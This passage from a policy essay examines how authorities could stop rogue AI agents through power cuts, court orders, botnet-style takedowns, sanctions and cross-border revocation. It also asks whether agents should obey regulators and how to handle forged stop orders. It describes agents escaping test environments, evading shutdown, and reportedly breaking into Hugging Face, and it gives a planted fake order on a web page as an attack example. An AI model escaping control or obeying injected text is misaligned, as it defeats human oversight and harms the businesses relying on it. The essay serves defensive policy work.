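Even a legally sound order has no effect if it goes to the wrong party. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want officials to establish where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. The provider can block the account if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, but officials may need several broader measures and much more coordination if an agent has left a test environment without its developer's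 knowledge.

Coordination is a serious weakness of network-level blocking, and Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed connection is a problem. Suppose officials need 20 carriers to block an agent, and each has a 95% chance of acting within the hour. If the carriers act independently, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising each carrier's reliability to 99% increases that to 82%. A single data centre operator who is 90% likely to comply with an order is more reliable than either group of carriers.

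### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues studied power cuts because people so often propose them as a last resort. Their scenario is more modest than a threat to civilisation, which might lead officials to quickly disregard legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting money from them as "consulting fees", while the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

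The model's developer can't stop this agent. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. An order to the developer under the AI Kill Switch Act therefore wouldn't stop the agent, and the firm would probably earn too little for the Act to cover it.

Somebody in the data centre could still switch off the machines. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that stopping an AI system in one building could be "trivially easy", according to the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. But the operator may refuse, and Colgan and colleagues found that officials couldn't lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting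 an industrial site, or for a computer in one place that endangers people thousands of miles away.

The Energy Department's emergency power over electricity does not expressly include disconnecting a customer. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department order companies to generate, deliver, interchange or transmit power, without notice or a hearing. The department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the two years since. It could argue that a rogue agent counts as an emergency, since the Act mentions "other causes" besides shortages, but it would also have to argue that the power to order delivery lets it order a disconnection. The D.C. Circuit recently rejected the department's broad reading of "emergency" in a case about a Michigan coal plant.

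Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding the building where the agent is running, backup power that may keep the building going, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The building is hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more places to look, most of them smaller. The government also relies on this kind of backup power. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their own generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning.

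If private firms won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, and they consider the grid "at best a weak backstop". A judge could order the data centre's operator to switch off particular machines and punish it for contempt if it refused. Such an order would be much narrower than cutting the building's power, which would stop every other tenant's computers. Delay is a serious drawback of going to court, although American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day when the evidence is ready.

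The study covers only the United States, and only agents that can't quickly start again elsewhere. A power cut is therefore useful against an agent that is dangerous enough to justify one and stays in a known building long enough for officials to get there. There may be some real incidents like this, but they seem too few to justify building a government switch into the grid. A list of data centre operators who can be reached at night, and a judge on call at the same hours, would probably help more. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

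### Entering somebody else's computer

When nobody with control will cooperate, the authority's remaining option is to access the computer directly. American law enforcement has done this for years against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The owners usually don't know their computers are infected, so officials can't wait for them to act.

In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled a botnet called Coreflood. When infected computers in the United States contacted the new server for instructions, it sent a command to stop the malicious program. The program could start again when a computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. The government asked owners for written consent before removing the program.

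In 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from the Qakbot botnet to servers under its own control, which instructed infected computers to download a program that disconnected them from the botnet. More than 700,000 computers worldwide were infected, including over 200,000 in the United States. The FBI worked with police in several European countries, which made it easier to act against servers abroad.

The FBI's removal of web shells from Microsoft email servers in 2021 shows how narrow such an operation can be. Microsoft disclosed on 2 March that hackers were exploiting its software. Software companies and public agencies then published detection tools and advice, and many owners removed the web shells themselves, but hundreds of shells remained at the end of the month. According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only that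 shell. Agents first took a copy as evidence. They removed only the shells that one early hacking group had left, each of which had its own file path.

During the operation, the FBI did not fix the weakness that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software they might have installed. It tried to notify the owners afterwards, by email from an official FBI address if it could find their contact details, and through their internet providers if it could not.

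A judge could authorise something similar against an agent that had installed itself on strangers' computers, since their owners would want it removed. A 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure would help, because it lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts.

That rule wouldn't apply to an agent that the furniture maker installed on its own computer, because nobody has hacked the machine. A web shell also has no legitimate use, whereas a purchasing agent may be ordering glue while also doing something illegal. The authority would need evidence against the owner or the agent, and should normally seize or disconnect the computer under an ordinary warrant instead of sending commands into software that it doesn't understand. Unlike deleting a web shell, interrupting an agent halfway through a payment may have unpredictable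 results.

### Software that nobody owns

Officials can use sanctions against people they can't arrest, because sanctions forbid everyone else to deal with those people. In 2022 the US Treasury tried to use them against Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency. Users paid coins into a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to a different address. North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money, but some people used it for privacy. One of the users who sued the Treasury had wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

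Programs called smart contracts ran Tornado Cash's pools automatically on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change at least 20 of these programs, and nobody has been able to alter or remove them since.

The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers foreigners' "property". In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) held for the Fifth Circuit appeals court that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property of that kind, so the Treasury had exceeded its authority. As Greenberg Traurig (2024) summarises the reasoning, nobody can own these contracts or exclude others from using them. Willett called the Treasury's concerns "undeniably legitimate" but left it to Congress to update the 1970s law. The Treasury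 took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

The ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it concerns only software that nobody can change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that contracts their developers can still upgrade may be open to sanctions. The US government can also pursue people. It charged two of Tornado Cash's developers with money laundering, and the Dutch authorities arrested a third.

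Most AI agents differ from those contracts because they run on a computer that somebody owns and can switch off, even if the agent's principal, like the furniture maker's owner, has disappeared. Model weights that anyone can download are more like the contracts. The developer may still own the copyright, but in practice it can't stop people from using copies they already have. A court might therefore allow sanctions against a foreign developer and its future services while doubting that they could cover every copy of the weights. Even a valid sanction would only forbid people to use the model, and wouldn't stop a copy that was already running.

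### Local copies and foreign hosts

Revoking the model-access key is the fastest way to stop an ordinary agent, but if a firm runs a published model on its own computer, there is no model provider that an authority can order to do this. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". She works for a vendor, but her point is hard to dispute if the aim is to stop every copy of a model.

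It matters less if the aim is to stop one agent from doing one kind of harm. If the furniture maker runs its purchasing agent on an old computer in the workshop, the bank can still freeze the payment token and the timber merchant can still reject the login. An agent that needs money, goods or access to somebody's records depends on other parties, wherever its model runs. Victims' own defences become more important against an agent that attacks computers without permission, because it depends much less on other parties.

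In the Arizona Daily Star's report, the law professor Thinh Nguyen says, probably rightly, that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked, because the harness could be anywhere and could use another model. But an order that stops most of the harm can still be worth making. Courts issue freezing orders knowing that some defendants have money the court won't find.

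A foreign host may be able to stop the agent but have no duty to obey the authority. If the furniture maker's agent runs on a server in another country, the authority usually has to ask that country's government for help. In 2013 an expert group appointed by President Obama estimated that other countries' requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty with more than 70 parties, provides contact points that operate day and night, but they mainly help preserve evidence and assist investigations. The treaty doesn't create a common order to suspend software.

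Countries with large providers rarely face this difficulty. When the United States restricted the two Claude models in June 2026, British users lost access without any British authority recognising the order, because an American company controlled the servers. Britain could have stopped British companies from using or supplying a model it distrusted, but it could not have cut off American users.

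### Recognising another country's revocations

European law already gives some digital orders effect across borders. Since August 2026, judicial authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider in another member state to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The provider's home country can object on limited grounds, including fundamental rights. An agreement on AI agents could use the same arrangement for short suspensions of their credentials. It would be harder to negotiate, because a suspension can interrupt someone's business, while handing over a copy of a record doesn't.

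The countries would first have to agree on which conduct justifies stopping an agent. Extradition treaties usually require the alleged act to be a crime in both countries, and a similar rule would suit agents. A British host should stop an agent that is breaking into German hospitals' computers, since that is illegal in both countries, but it shouldn't have to stop an agent because a Chinese regulator dislikes what the agent writes about the Communist Party.

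The host country would also need enough information to decide whether to trust the order. At a minimum, the order should name the authority and the agent, state the legal ground, summarise the evidence and give an expiry date. Somebody also has to hear the principal's objection. The issuing country has the evidence, but the principal may have no lawyer there, so the principal should be able to ask a local court for a temporary stay while the case continues abroad.

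Interpol's experience suggests that automatically recognising foreign revocations would be a mistake. Interpol circulates red notices, which are requests to locate and arrest wanted people, and each member country decides what legal effect to give them. Its constitution prohibits political cases, but governments have still used notices to pursue critics abroad. If every bank and merchant had to honour every government's revocations, an unscrupulous government could stop any agent anywhere.

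A shared status list could let each country choose which suspensions to recognise. Each entry would record which authority had suspended the agent and on what ground, and a relying party's software would apply only the entries that its own country recognised. A French merchant might apply German orders about computer break-ins immediately, American ones only after a French official had approved them, and none from countries without independent courts. The furniture maker's agent would then work in some countries but not others. This is untidy, but no worse than having a driving licence that only some countries accept.

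### When the principal says continue

The authority may send its order directly to the agent. For example, the furniture maker may tell its agent to keep buying while a cybersecurity agency sends the agent a message ordering it to stop. Whether the agent should obey the agency depends partly on its developer's published rules, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has treated regulators as a direct source of commands.

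Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information to consider. The constitution gives high priority to not undermining human oversight, and says Claude should stop on a genuine instruction from Anthropic, even if it disagrees. It says Anthropic has this special position because current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude. A regulator would therefore do better to send its order to Anthropic than to the agent.

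The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, likewise gives no authority by default to instructions in web pages, files or tool outputs. It tells models not to break the law or pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown, but it also tells them not to appoint themselves enforcers of the law. An official order could still change what the agent should do, because continuing might now be illegal.

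Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors went further in a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their principals. They base this on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want. An employee who breaks into a supplier's office is still responsible even if the boss ordered it, and O'Keefe and his co-authors don't want firms to gain an advantage by giving such work to software.

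| | Whose instructions the agent follows | A principal's illegal request | A regulator's order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic's, the business's and the user's | Claude weighs the law and the harm, and always refuses certain extreme acts | Information, unless it comes through Anthropic or another principal |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's, the developer's and the user's | The model must not act illegally | No authority by default, but it may make continuing illegal |
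| Law-following AI | The principal's, within the law | The agent refuses | Binding if the law makes it binding |

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two difficulties with applying human laws to agents. Many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for software. Some acts are also harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. A person who checks a merchant's prices ten times a day does no harm, but a million agents that each check every second could bring down its website. An order to stop avoids much of these difficulties. If a competent authority has named the agent and told it to stop placing orders, the agent can tell how to comply without working out its own intentions.

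The authority may still have no power over this agent, or a court may have just suspended the order. The furniture maker's lawyer might know this when the agent doesn't. An agent that has good reason to think an order is genuine should pause the disputed activity, tell its principal and provider, and keep its records. It shouldn't report its principal to the police or decide for itself what else the authority might want. If a sudden stop would be dangerous, as with an agent that controls the temperature of a hospital's medicines, the order should specify a safe state or a human who will take over.

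A more basic objection to relying on the agent is that a language model can read a rule and break it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines which operate properly are "embodiments of law", but that describes a calculator better than a language model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months after the company published a specification that told its models not to act illegally, though the agents were running without the safeguards on its public products. A duty to comply would make ordinary agents easier to stop, but it offers the least protection against the agents that most need stopping. Officials would therefore still have to send the order to someone who controls the credentials or the machines.

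### Forged orders

An agent that obeyed every message that appeared to come from the government would be easy to sabotage. A furniture maker's competitor could put a false suspension order on a web page that the furniture maker's purchasing agent visits. The agent would stop buying, and the furniture maker would miss the week's lowest price for oak.

If stopping causes little loss, it might seem safer for the agent to pause whenever an order could be real. By the earlier calculation for a single agent, pausing while somebody checks is worthwhile if there is more than about a 2.4% chance that the order is genuine and the agent is doing harm.

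But forgers would notice the policy and send false orders, so any given order would be less likely to be genuine. If 1,000 false orders each stopped the agent for ten minutes, the firm would lose almost seven days of work, or about $8.3 million at the earlier cost of $50,000 an hour, and the chance that an order was genuine would be far below the threshold. The better solution is to have software verify the digital signature on each order, which takes less than a second, so that nobody has to guess. Each order should also carry a unique number and an expiry date, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

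The harness or a gateway should check the signature on an order, because a persuasive message might convince a language model to accept a bad signature. Ordinary software rejects a signature it can't verify. The software also needs a trustworthy list of which authorities may give orders and on what matters, much like the European lists of qualified issuers, so that a timber regulator can't stop an agent over a tax dispute.

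Signatures don't help if someone steals the authority's key or a dishonest official uses it. If an order targets one agent, the provider could comply at once and call the authority afterwards to confirm the order, because a mistake would disrupt one firm for only a few hours. The authority also needs a way to cancel a stolen key quickly, so every harness and gateway must check whether the authority's credential is still valid.
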